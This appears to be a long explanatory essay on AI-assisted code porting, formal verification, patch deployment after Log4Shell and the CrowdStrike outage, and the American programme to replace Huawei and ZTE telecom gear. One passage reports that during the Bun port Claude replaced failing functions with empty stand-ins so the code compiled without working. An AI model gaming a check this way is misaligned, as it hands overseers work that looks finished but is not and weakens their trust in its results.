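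None of the translated code worked at first. Once Claude had sorted out how the parts depended on one another, the compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, reported about 16,000 errors. Agents cleared them in about 12 hours, according to Gergely Orosz's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Getting the tests to pass took about five more days. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the change, which added just over a million lines. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

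Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When a mistake kept happening, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands that caused this. Orosz concludes that a similar project needs very strong tests, an engineer who knows the code and is eager to do the work, and a willingness to spend heavily on a model without knowing how well it will do.

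### What the tests caught and missed

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. The tests made 1.39 million checks on one Linux system. They let Sumner accept a million lines of Rust that he could not have read closely in 11 days. He read samples alongside the Zig code, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and confirmed that no tests were being skipped.

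The tests still missed some faults. By July, Sumner had counted 19 regressions, or things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked a result and also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust treated it as a check for developers only and left it out of the version for users. As a result, a feature sometimes broke for users even though the developers' version worked.

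The team fixed all 19 before the first stable release in Rust on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed 202 fixes, at least seven of them for regressions in version 1.4.0. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. It is unclear from the release notes which regressions came from the port, because version 1.4 also made many other changes, including to how Bun manages memory and handles streams of data. The total for the port may therefore be higher than 19.

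The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the last Zig version. When he built the same project 2,000 times in a row, the Zig version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version about 0.6. Outside users have confirmed parts of this account. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reported that a memory leak and a database-connection failure disappeared in its tests of the Rust version. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

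The port did not make Bun completely memory-safe. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its checks, often so Bun can call libraries in C or C++. Those libraries have the same weaknesses as before. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, responded to Sumner with a critical essay, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). In a forum thread about the essay, one commenter objects that $165,000 understates the price of a proper rewrite, because Bun still needs work to turn translated Zig into the kind of Rust an expert would write. That is a fair point about cost, but it matters less for security, because the compiler already checks the other 96% of the Rust code.

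### Plans to translate far more code

The largest body of memory-unsafe code is in C and C++, which developers used for most operating systems and many shared libraries. The American defence research agency DARPA (2024) started a programme called TRACTOR to translate old C code into Rust automatically. It notes that the Department of Defense depends heavily on long-lived systems in such languages. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets a higher standard than Sumner did, calling for code that matches what a skilled Rust developer would write and eliminates all memory-safety flaws. Researchers are combining language models with older tools that analyse a program's text or its behaviour as it runs, and a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results.

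TRACTOR has produced research tools but not a general converter. In July 2025, DARPA awarded $5 million to a team from four universities to build tools that convert C to Rust and verify the result (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). A year later, *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) described Intel's tool, which uses a language model and tests whether the old and new programs behave alike. According to the paper, no deterministic tool (one that always gives the same output for the same input) can yet turn every C program into safe Rust.

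C is also harder to translate than Zig. When one part of a C program passes a list to another, it often passes only the address where the list starts. The code may not record the list's length or which part should free its memory. A translator has to work this out from the rest of the program, and sometimes has to reorganise how data moves to satisfy Rust's rules. Zig programs usually pass a list's length along with its address, which made part of Sumner's task easier.

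*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a non-profit organisation to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 for about $100 million, or a dollar a line. The organisation would apply existing AI tools to open-source libraries instead of developing new methods. Model usage in the Bun port cost about 31 cents a line, so 100 million lines would cost about $31 million at the same rate. If supervision also scaled in proportion, it would take about 2,050 engineer-days, or seven months for ten engineers working every day.

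The budget therefore looks plausible for the translation alone, but libraries would need more supervision than this estimate allows. Bun was one program with very good tests, and its creator could merge the result himself. The 100 million lines would be spread over many libraries with different owners. According to a daily.dev summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, current tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with oversight, less than a hundredth of Bun's size. The summary also lists raising the $100 million as a remaining challenge, so the project may not have the money yet.

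IFP wants to start with libraries that many programs depend on, with few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation. The last two conditions often conflict, because a project with few maintainers will probably have few tests too. In August 2025, before the Bun port, IFP already considered human review a bigger limit than translation. Maintainers who lack the time to review a short patch would have to take responsibility for a whole new library, perhaps in a language they do not know. IFP sensibly suggests involving maintainers early and helping users switch, but both take people's time.

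The benefit would still be large. IFP attributes about 70% of security flaws in C and C++ code to memory errors, and reports that Android cut the share of its flaws caused by these errors from 76% to 24% over six years. Attackers could still exploit other flaws or use methods such as tricking employees into giving up their passwords.

### Code that is harder to check

Without good tests, developers first have to find out what the old program does. AI can propose inputs, and developers can run the old and new versions on them and compare the results. This gives them many more checks, but it treats the old program as correct. The Bun port copied an error that could make the program write just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program at that point, so users saw a crash instead of silent damage to memory. A check for identical behaviour might have counted the crash as the mistake.

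Somebody also has to decide which old behaviours to keep. Suppose a payroll program has always rounded half-pennies down. An agent can discover this, but it cannot tell from the code whether the company intended it or whether another program relies on it. The employees who know may have left. A large test suite would already have settled many such questions, but a project without one has to settle them during the rewrite.

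When code controls hardware, whether it is correct may depend on what happens outside the computer. For example, a program might open a valve by writing a number to a fixed address in memory. A test on a laptop can confirm that the program writes the number, but not that the valve opens in time. Developers can simulate the equipment, but the simulation may leave out the fault that matters. If they have only one test pump, sixty-four agents cannot all try their changes on it at the same time. Changes to products such as medical devices may also need a regulator's approval. Rust offers less protection here too, because direct access to hardware generally requires unsafe code.

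Old designs can cause problems even in ordinary software. Ladybird, an open-source browser project, considered Rust in 2024 and rejected it. Web browsers traditionally arrange their data in deep hierarchies in which each type inherits features from another, and Rust does not suit that style. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) explains that the project has since adopted Rust and is rewriting parts of the browser in it. Rewriting only some parts lets a team start with the code that is easiest to translate, but the remaining C++ code keeps its risks.

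### The proof of seL4

A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing, such as letting any user read the payroll. Tests might miss such an error because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Formal verification can cover every case by producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must and must not do.

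The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the memory and hardware that all other programs use, so a flaw in it can undermine every other protection on the machine. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes how a team in Australia proved the kernel correct. It had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (direct instructions to the processor). The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C.

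The specification describes each request that a program can make of the kernel and what should happen as a result, without saying how the C code does it. The team then showed that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. To do this, they defined a relation R that matches each state c of the real kernel with a state a in the specification. For every possible request, they had to prove that

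if R(a, c) holds and the C code can move from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

If the kernel starts in a state that matches the specification, it therefore still matches after any number of requests. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. A reader who trusts Isabelle's small core of checking rules can know the proof is valid without reading its 200,000 lines.

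The proof took about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into seL4 itself, and the rest into methods and tools that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Earlier testing and other checks had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof effort found another 144. The team thought it could prove a second, similar kernel in about six person-years. At the rate of the first proof, though, verifying the 100 million lines in the Great Refactor would take roughly 230,000 person-years, which is not feasible without automation.

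The result also depends on assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code faithfully, that the assembly code and boot code were correct, and that the hardware worked as its makers described. A later proof covered the compiled program on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted there. Hardware remains a risk. In 2018, researchers described Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. A proof that assumes the processor follows its published rules cannot rule out such an attack.

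### A valid proof of the wrong program

Even when every assumption holds, the specification may leave out something that people want. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements that could be in the wrong order. The proof is short and valid, but the program loses all the data. The table uses the input 3, 1, 3 to show how the developer might try to repair the specification.

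| Specification | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same distinct values | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order, and each value appears as often as in the input | None |

The last version of the specification is enough for plain numbers, but the developer may be sorting bank payments by date. The specification allows two payments on the same day to appear in either order, and one order might push an account into debt before a deposit arrives. Only somebody who knows how the bank handles payments can say whether the order matters.

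Something similar happened during the Bun port. Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the parts compiled but did not do their work. He noticed and told the reviewers to reject suspicious workarounds. The test suite would probably have caught many of the empty functions later, but a program with few tests would not have had that protection.

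AI can help find gaps in a specification. A developer can ask it to write the worst program that still meets the specification, and this can expose a missing requirement in seconds. The first three rows of the table are examples of what such a search might produce. A person still has to recognise that the result is unacceptable, and people may never notice a harmful program that the search misses.

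### How often AI can write the proof

Proof search suits AI well because a checker rejects every invalid attempt, so a person needs to see only the one that passes. That proof is equally valid whether an expert or an unreliable model wrote it. But the developers must check that the model has not changed the statement it was supposed to prove or added an assumption that makes the proof easier.

Success rates in 2025 depended heavily on the task and the language. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tested models on 189 small programming problems in Lean, a language that is also a proof assistant. With one attempt per problem, the best model wrote correct code for more than 60% of them and a satisfactory specification for about half, but proved fewer than 5%. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) supplied the specifications and required models to write code with a proof. The models succeeded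 on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. The tasks differed between languages, so harder problems may explain some of the gap. On an older set of Dafny tasks that required only proofs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Those tasks were mostly small, and real systems involve long chains of definitions. *VeruSAGE* (Yang et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, and the best agent completed over 80% of them. *Stepwise* (2026) combined a language model with Isabelle's existing tools and proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems it tried. That is impressive for work that once took experts years, but it doesn't mean that AI can now do 77.6% of the work on a new system like seL4. Experts had already chosen the theorems and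 split the argument into manageable pieces, and the unproved theorems may be much harder than average. The original proofs were also public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude had also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Gopinathan then tested the new version with more than 100 million inputs, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He found no memory errors in the code covered by proofs, but he found two faults outside it, a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs and a way to crash the library through a part that nobody had verified.

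The seL4 figures allow a rough estimate of how much work faster proof search could save. The team spent about four person-months writing the specification, 2.2 person-years on the kernel and 20 person-years on the proof, or about 22.5 person-years in total. If AI made the proof a hundred times faster and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 2.7 person-years. The proof would be less than a tenth of that, and design and specification would be the rest. The estimate is optimistic because the team kept revising the specification as the proof exposed mistakes in it. Some of the 20 person-years therefore went into deciding what the kernel should do, which a proof checker cannot settle.

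A rewrite partly avoids the problem, because the developers can specify that the new program must behave exactly like the old one instead of writing a full description of it. AI can then look for a proof that it does. However, the new program will keep any old error that the developers have not listed as an exception. A rewrite may still be worthwhile for a library that many other programs rely on, since a faithful copy in Rust removes most of the memory flaws and surprises few users.

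### From written code to released code

After merging the port, Bun's team took another 98 days to publish a stable release. The port itself took 11 days, about 33 times faster than the year Sumner had estimated for doing it by hand. If a port by hand had also needed 98 days after merging, the whole job would have taken 463 days instead of 109, or about four times as long. The team was adding other features during those 98 days, so the port alone might have reached users sooner. Claude Code's developers adopted the port only 34 days after the merge, but they work for the same company as Bun's developers and could get help quickly if something broke.

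Wider evidence also shows a gap between writing and releasing code. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues estimated that pull requests rose to 2.09 times baseline with AI. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for others to review and merge. Doubling them gives colleagues more code to check, and the figure does not measure how much of that code reached users.

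Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. The real gap may be smaller, because developers can put more changes into each release, which a count of releases would miss. They may also make more small changes for the same result, which would inflate coding activity.

If neither effect is large, Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much work lies outside coding. Coding 2.8 times faster produces 1.3 times as many releases if coding was originally about 36% of the work on each release. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and preparing the release. On those assumptions, even instant coding would increase releases by only about 56%, unless developers also sped up the other work.

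## Installing fixes on running systems: Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike outage

Once a patch is released, someone still has to install it on the machines that run the old version. On a phone this usually takes just a restart, but the operators of a bank or a waterworks have to find every copy of the faulty program, check that the new version works with their other systems, and choose a time to switch over.

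### One library inside thousands of products

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep a log of their activity, such as who signed in and which errors occurred. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that could fetch data from another server when a logged message contained a certain kind of reference. Eight years later, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that attackers could make the library fetch code from their server and run it just by getting a line of text into the log, for instance by typing it into a sign-in box. The flaw is CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell.

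According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of American officials and industry experts, the engineer reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 and the maintainers released a corrected version 16 days later, on 10 December. They had planned to take longer, but on 9 December a Chinese security firm posted a picture of a working exploit. The maintainers develop their code in public, so anyone could have seen the fix before its release. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that somebody had worked out the flaw from a trial version of 6 December, though it could not verify this. Researchers then looked harder at Log4j and found more flaws. The maintainers released three further upgrades by 28 December, so an organisation that installed each one promptly upgraded four times in under three weeks.

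Installation took far longer because few organisations knew where they had Log4j. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, and companies had built those packages into products. A hospital might buy a scheduling system whose reporting tool included Log4j, though nobody at the hospital had heard of Log4j. The maintainers had no list of users, and common scanning tools often missed copies nested several packages deep. Some suppliers provide a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, but the Board found no organisation that had used one to locate Log4j. Organisations that found a copy in a product often had to wait for the seller to update it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 18 years of work for one person.

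The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Later counts fit that forecast. Veracode, a security company, examined more than 38,000 applications in late 2023 and found that 2.8% still used a version with the original flaw. In 2024 Sonatype, which runs the main public store of Java components, reported that about 13% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions. Not every download ends up on a running system, but the figure suggests that the problem lasts partly because people keep making new vulnerable copies. Developers' tools often fetch whichever version is listed in an old project file.

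Attackers did less damage than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It was cautious about this finding because many organisations did not record such attacks and nobody collected the reports centrally. Thousands of security staff had also worked through that December to prevent attacks, so the outcome is weak evidence that slow patching is safe.

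### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines a small file of new detection rules. One rule needed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list. Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole machine. Falcon also starts early in the boot process, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

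CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had failed, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on them.

According to the company's root-cause analysis, published that August, an automated checker approved the file because the checker was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Earlier rules had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read a value there. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, and some deliberately stayed a version or two behind, but that setting did not apply to rule files. CrowdStrike sent those to everybody at once to protect customers against new attacks within minutes, which is much the same reasoning that advocates of faster patching use.

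A machine that crashed on starting could not reliably download the corrected file. Some machines recovered after several restarts, when the download finished before the next crash. On many others, somebody had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand, often after typing in a long recovery key because the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the outage began, that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

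### How operators guard against a bad update

The most direct protection is staged release, in which the operator installs a change on a small group of machines, watches them, and then moves on to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million machines that failed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have failed. The company now releases rule files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Staging works only if the first group resembles the rest and the fault appears while the operator is still watching that group. A day of observation would miss, for example, a payroll error that occurs only at the end of the month.

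Rollback means returning to the previous version. It has to work when the new version does not, so some systems keep a complete copy of the old version and start from that if the new one fails. Rollback is harder if the new version has already converted a database to a format the old one cannot read.

Large organisations also require change approval. A named person or committee reviews what will change, how the tests went and how staff would undo the change, then accepts the risk or refuses. Staff often have to install the patch during a maintenance window, an agreed period when they may take the system down, such as two hours early on Sunday. If the patch isn't ready by then, they wait for the next window.

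All this takes time that attackers can use. Another day of observation is worthwhile if

q × B > h × A

where q is the chance that the extra day reveals a fault serious enough to stop the release, B is the harm avoided by stopping it, h is the chance of an attack through the open flaw that day, and A is the harm such an attack would do. Suppose q is 0.1% and a bad update would cost £10 million. The extra day is then worth £10,000. If h is 0.05% and an attack would cost £5 million, waiting costs £2,500, so the operator should wait. If AI helps attackers and h rises tenfold, waiting costs £25,000 and the operator should install the patch at once. Nobody knows these values precisely, but they differ so much between systems that a single timetable for all patches makes little sense.

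### Installation times and exploitation times

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, for the first time in the study's 19 years, exploiting software flaws has overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network. The incidents in the study date from November 2024 to October 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to anyone.

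Patch installation slowed over roughly the same period. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully patched 26% of the flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as already exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives some of the data behind the study. Abbasi writes for Qualys, which sells patch-management tools, and his figures count each flaw on each machine separately. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing the case stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is much longer, but it measures how long an organisation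 takes to resolve a flaw completely, so a few slow machines can determine the result.

Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for repair that depends on human triage, approvals and maintenance windows. Abbasi goes further, saying that no extra staff, tools or process improvements can close the gap, leaving automatic repair as the only option. His own figures only partly support him. Over four years, the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open at day 28 grew from 31 million to 184 million. Organisations therefore closed about 38 million cases within 28 days at the start of the period and about 343 million at the end. Qualys may have been watching more machines, but organisations clearly could close more cases. The evidence is stronger for a limit on how quickly a single repair can be made.

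Attackers move faster than defenders install fixes. Less than two hours after Log4Shell was disclosed, one technology company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable machines. In 2022, attackers took apart updates from VMware, a maker of software for running virtual computers, and worked out the flaws within 48 hours of release. AI makes it easier to exploit disclosed flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025) report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public descriptions and the history of the code to exploit several serious flaws within hours. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build exploits from public clues, which weakens any attempt to keep a flaw secret while developers prepare a fix.

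Attackers still exploit only a small share of published flaws, as Mosk's figures for large vendors showed. But they may need only hours to exploit the few they choose, while the median organisation needs six weeks to install a fix.

The delay is longer still when counted from the first private report. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes an estimate by the security vendor Tuskira that three to five months pass between the private disclosure of a flaw and the installation of a fix at a company. The maintainer has to write the patch, databases and commercial scanners have to add the flaw, and the company has to test the patch. Tuskira based the estimate on these steps, so it is less reliable than a measurement of actual fixes would be. It is still plausible, because maintainers alone often take longer than the 90 days Anthropic allowed them.

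### Temporary protections and the three-day deadline

In June 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws much faster. The order applies four tests: whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether it would let them take control, and whether they are already using it. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws met all four tests, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The new timetable applies from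 7 December 2026.

Three days is too short for the two to six weeks of tests that Tuskira considers common for ordinary software packages. Operators who cannot skip the tests can protect the system temporarily. During the Log4j emergency, they

- deleted the part of the library that contained the flaw,
- stopped vulnerable servers from connecting to outside machines, so that they could not fetch an attacker's code,
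- filtered incoming messages that looked like attacks, and
- disconnected some machines until an upgrade was ready.

These measures reduce h in the inequality above, which makes longer testing reasonable. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, lets a cloud provider make a flaw unreachable from the internet, or impossible to exploit automatically, instead of repairing it fully by the deadline.

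Temporary protections have drawbacks. A filter can miss an attack written in an unfamiliar way, and disconnecting a server also cuts off the people who use it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that such measures helped in the short term, but that later advice replaced some of them and gave staff more work. Temporary protections also leave the flaw in place, so if a technician reconnects an isolated machine a year later without knowing why it was isolated, the flaw is exposed to attack again.

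### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, run motors and switch electricity. Their operators usually care most about keeping the process running safely, since a restart can spoil a batch of chemicals or leave homes without water. A nuclear power station typically shuts down to refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and an oil refinery can run for years between major shutdowns. If a plant can patch a controller only during one shutdown a year, and patches are released at random times, the average wait is six months. AI can help engineers prepare the patch in time for the shutdown, but it does not make the shutdown happen sooner.

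The operator may also have to wait for the equipment manufacturer. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, was simple to fix, and owners of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly. Murphy and Stone report that products with a built-in web server, including industrial control systems, took weeks to fix because their makers had to take in the corrected server, rebuild the device's software, test it extensively and send out an update. Where the maker had gone out of business, no update came. Owners of such equipment have to replace it or keep it isolated.

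Some sites are remote, and operators deliberately keep some controllers off any network, so an engineer has to drive there with the update. Updating is easier at plants with a spare controller, because staff can update the spare, switch to it and then update the other. Without a spare, a plant may have to rely mainly on isolation for months, separating its controllers from the office network and allowing remote access only while an engineer needs it.

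### Small and poorly staffed organisations

A small firm can often restart its computers whenever it likes, but it is more likely to lack a person whose job is to install patches. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

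Large companies can have the same problem. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw. Staff at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, patched their systems within days but missed an application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company shut it down on 30 July. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to make a full inventory of its systems and automate its patching, but it had not done so.

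Murphy and Stone argue that many careless firms have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI greatly reduces the effort each attack takes, those firms become worth attacking. Writing patches faster would not help a firm that doesn't install them. Murphy and Stone add that writing fixes was not the bottleneck for most systems, since vendors fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero within its deadline, including extensions. That was a fair reading in 2025, but volunteer projects have not come close to that rate with the flaws Anthropic reported.

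Small organisations would probably benefit most from having someone else install their patches. A dentist who uses an online booking service gets the fix when the provider updates its servers, and a laptop with automatic updates gets fixes without its owner having to install them. Both arrangements make customers depend on how carefully the supplier releases changes, and a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed many customers' computers in 2024.

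### What AI can shorten

| Task | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Searching files, logs and network traffic for affected programs | Gaining access to every system, and getting answers from suppliers |
| Ranking | Finding which machines use the faulty feature and who can reach them | Agreeing which services may stop |
| Compatibility tests | Writing tests, running them and tracing failures | Waiting for rare events or scarce test equipment |
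| Release and rollback | Watching for errors and restoring the old version | Observation, downtime and visits to machines that no longer respond |
| Approval | Gathering the evidence and drafting the request | A decision by the person who answers for the result |

AI may help most by ranking which systems to patch first. In an example from Tuskira, a critical flaw in the nginx web server seems to affect 1,200 installations, but only three need emergency treatment. The rest lack the faulty component, have it switched off, are out of an attacker's reach or are behind a filter. An AI agent could make those checks in an afternoon, and staff could patch the three servers the same day. The results depend on an accurate inventory, however, and the agent would have missed an unlisted server like the one Equifax forgot.

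Murphy and Stone think that AI could have found that server by analysing logs and network traffic. They also warn that every company's network is different, so connecting such a tool takes money and staff time that the firms most in need of it lack.

Faster testing would remove only part of the three to five months, or about 13 to 22 weeks. If AI reduced Tuskira's two to six weeks of validation to nothing, 11 to 16 weeks would remain, most of it spent waiting for maintainers, suppliers and maintenance windows.

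### Letting AI approve low-risk changes

Abbasi wants confirmed flaws to go straight to automatic repair. A more cautious proposal would let an AI system approve only low-risk changes. Many companies already do something similar. A manager approves a type of routine change once, and staff then make that change whenever they need to. The AI system would decide whether a patch belongs to an approved type.

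"Low-risk" here describes what the patch might break, which has little to do with how dangerous the flaw is. A browser update can fix a flaw that attackers are using today and still be easy to undo. The proposal would help most with patches like that. Approving patches for the 60% of flaws that can wait for an upgrade would mainly save staff time.

The CrowdStrike outage is the best argument against having AI review patches. The company treated rule files as routine, and an automated checker approved the faulty one because it was built on the same mistaken assumption as the program. An AI reviewer could misjudge a patch just as badly. If thousands of organisations used the same model, they might all approve the same bad patch on the same night, whereas human committees would make different mistakes at different times. An attacker might also disguise a malicious update as a routine one to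 get past the reviewer.

Supporters can reply that safety need not depend on the AI system's judgement. A manager could let the system update at most 1% of the machines at first. A separate, simple program that the AI system cannot change would then check that those machines still start and serve their users, and restore the old version if they don't. CrowdStrike's file would have failed that check within minutes. The manager would still be accountable, but for this rule rather than each patch, and could study it more carefully than hundreds of separate requests.

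This reply is convincing for office laptops and for web servers with spares, provided staff regularly test the rollback. It is much weaker where damage appears slowly. A patch that makes a bank calculate interest wrongly could pass every automatic check and corrupt a month of accounts, and reinstalling the old program would not correct them. The reply also fails when there is no small first group to test on. A waterworks with a single controller for its chlorine pumps cannot try the patch on 1% of its controllers first, so it still needs an engineer on site, a planned shutdown and someone with the authority to restart the supply.

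## Buying and replacing equipment: Huawei gear and power transformers

An owner has to replace a device, rather than patch it, when its maker has stopped issuing updates or the owner no longer trusts the maker. That means buying new equipment and finding somebody to install it, usually while customers go on using the service. The American programme to remove Chinese equipment from telephone networks provides good evidence of how long this takes, because the regulator has to report on it to Congress every 180 days.

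### The law and the missing money

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. American lawmakers feared that China could use their equipment for espionage, since Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). The companies have denied the accusation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, runs Rip and Replace, the programme for removing the equipment. According to the FCC, the president signed the law creating the programme on 12 March 2020.

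The law promised to reimburse small providers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. The first money, $1.895 billion, came on 27 December 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each provider then had to work out what its network contained, estimate the cost of replacing the equipment and submit a timetable. The FCC published a catalogue of typical prices to help with the estimates. The inventory mattered because a provider must eventually certify that it has removed all of the equipment that was in its network on the day it applied.

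The FCC approved the applications in July 2022, 28 months after the law. By then it had accepted cost estimates of $4.98 billion, more than it had available, so it gave each provider about 39.5% of what the work would cost. The providers still had to remove all the equipment. They had a year to claim their first payment and another year to finish, but the FCC repeatedly extended the deadlines while the money was short. In December 2024 Congress allowed it to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Announces Additional Congressional Funding for the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks*. The FCC released the money in April 2025 and set a new deadline of 8 May 2026 for most providers. It has since repaid the loan with the proceeds of a radio frequency auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*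 (2026).

### Where the time went

The dates allow a rough division of the delay. The table stops at November 2026, the extended deadline for most of the unfinished projects.

| Period | Months | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| March to December 2020 | 9.5 | No money |
| December 2020 to July 2022 | 18.5 | Rules, inventories, applications and approvals |
| July 2022 to April 2025 | 33 | Money for about 40% of the cost |
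| April 2025 to May 2026 | 13 | Supply, crews, permits and weather |
| May to November 2026 | 6 | The same, under extended deadlines |

On this division, lack of money accounts for 42.5 of the 80 months, just over half. That is probably too high, because providers did a good deal of work with the money they had. They had spent $1.4 billion by June 2025, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025). Even so, the longest delay came from a lack of money, not a physical limit, and Congress could have ended it by voting for more funding.

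Physical obstacles remained after the work was fully funded. Viaero Wireless, a rural provider, had earlier told the FCC that it "simply cannot complete" the work without more money, as PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear* reports. In March 2026, with all its costs covered, Viaero asked for more time because it could not get enough antennas, power equipment or installation crews.

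By December 2025 providers had certified that the work was complete for 13 of the 126 approved applications. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counts 53, or 42%, by 15 June 2026. Some of the increase came from certifications filed after the work was done, because the FCC had already estimated in December that the work was complete for 21%. In September the FCC extended one provider's deadline to March 2027, and Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*, reports another 14 extensions in October. Level 3, whose applications the FCC approved only in 2025, has until May 2027, more than seven years after the law passed. It has received less than 30% of its estimated costs.

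### Parts, crews and customers

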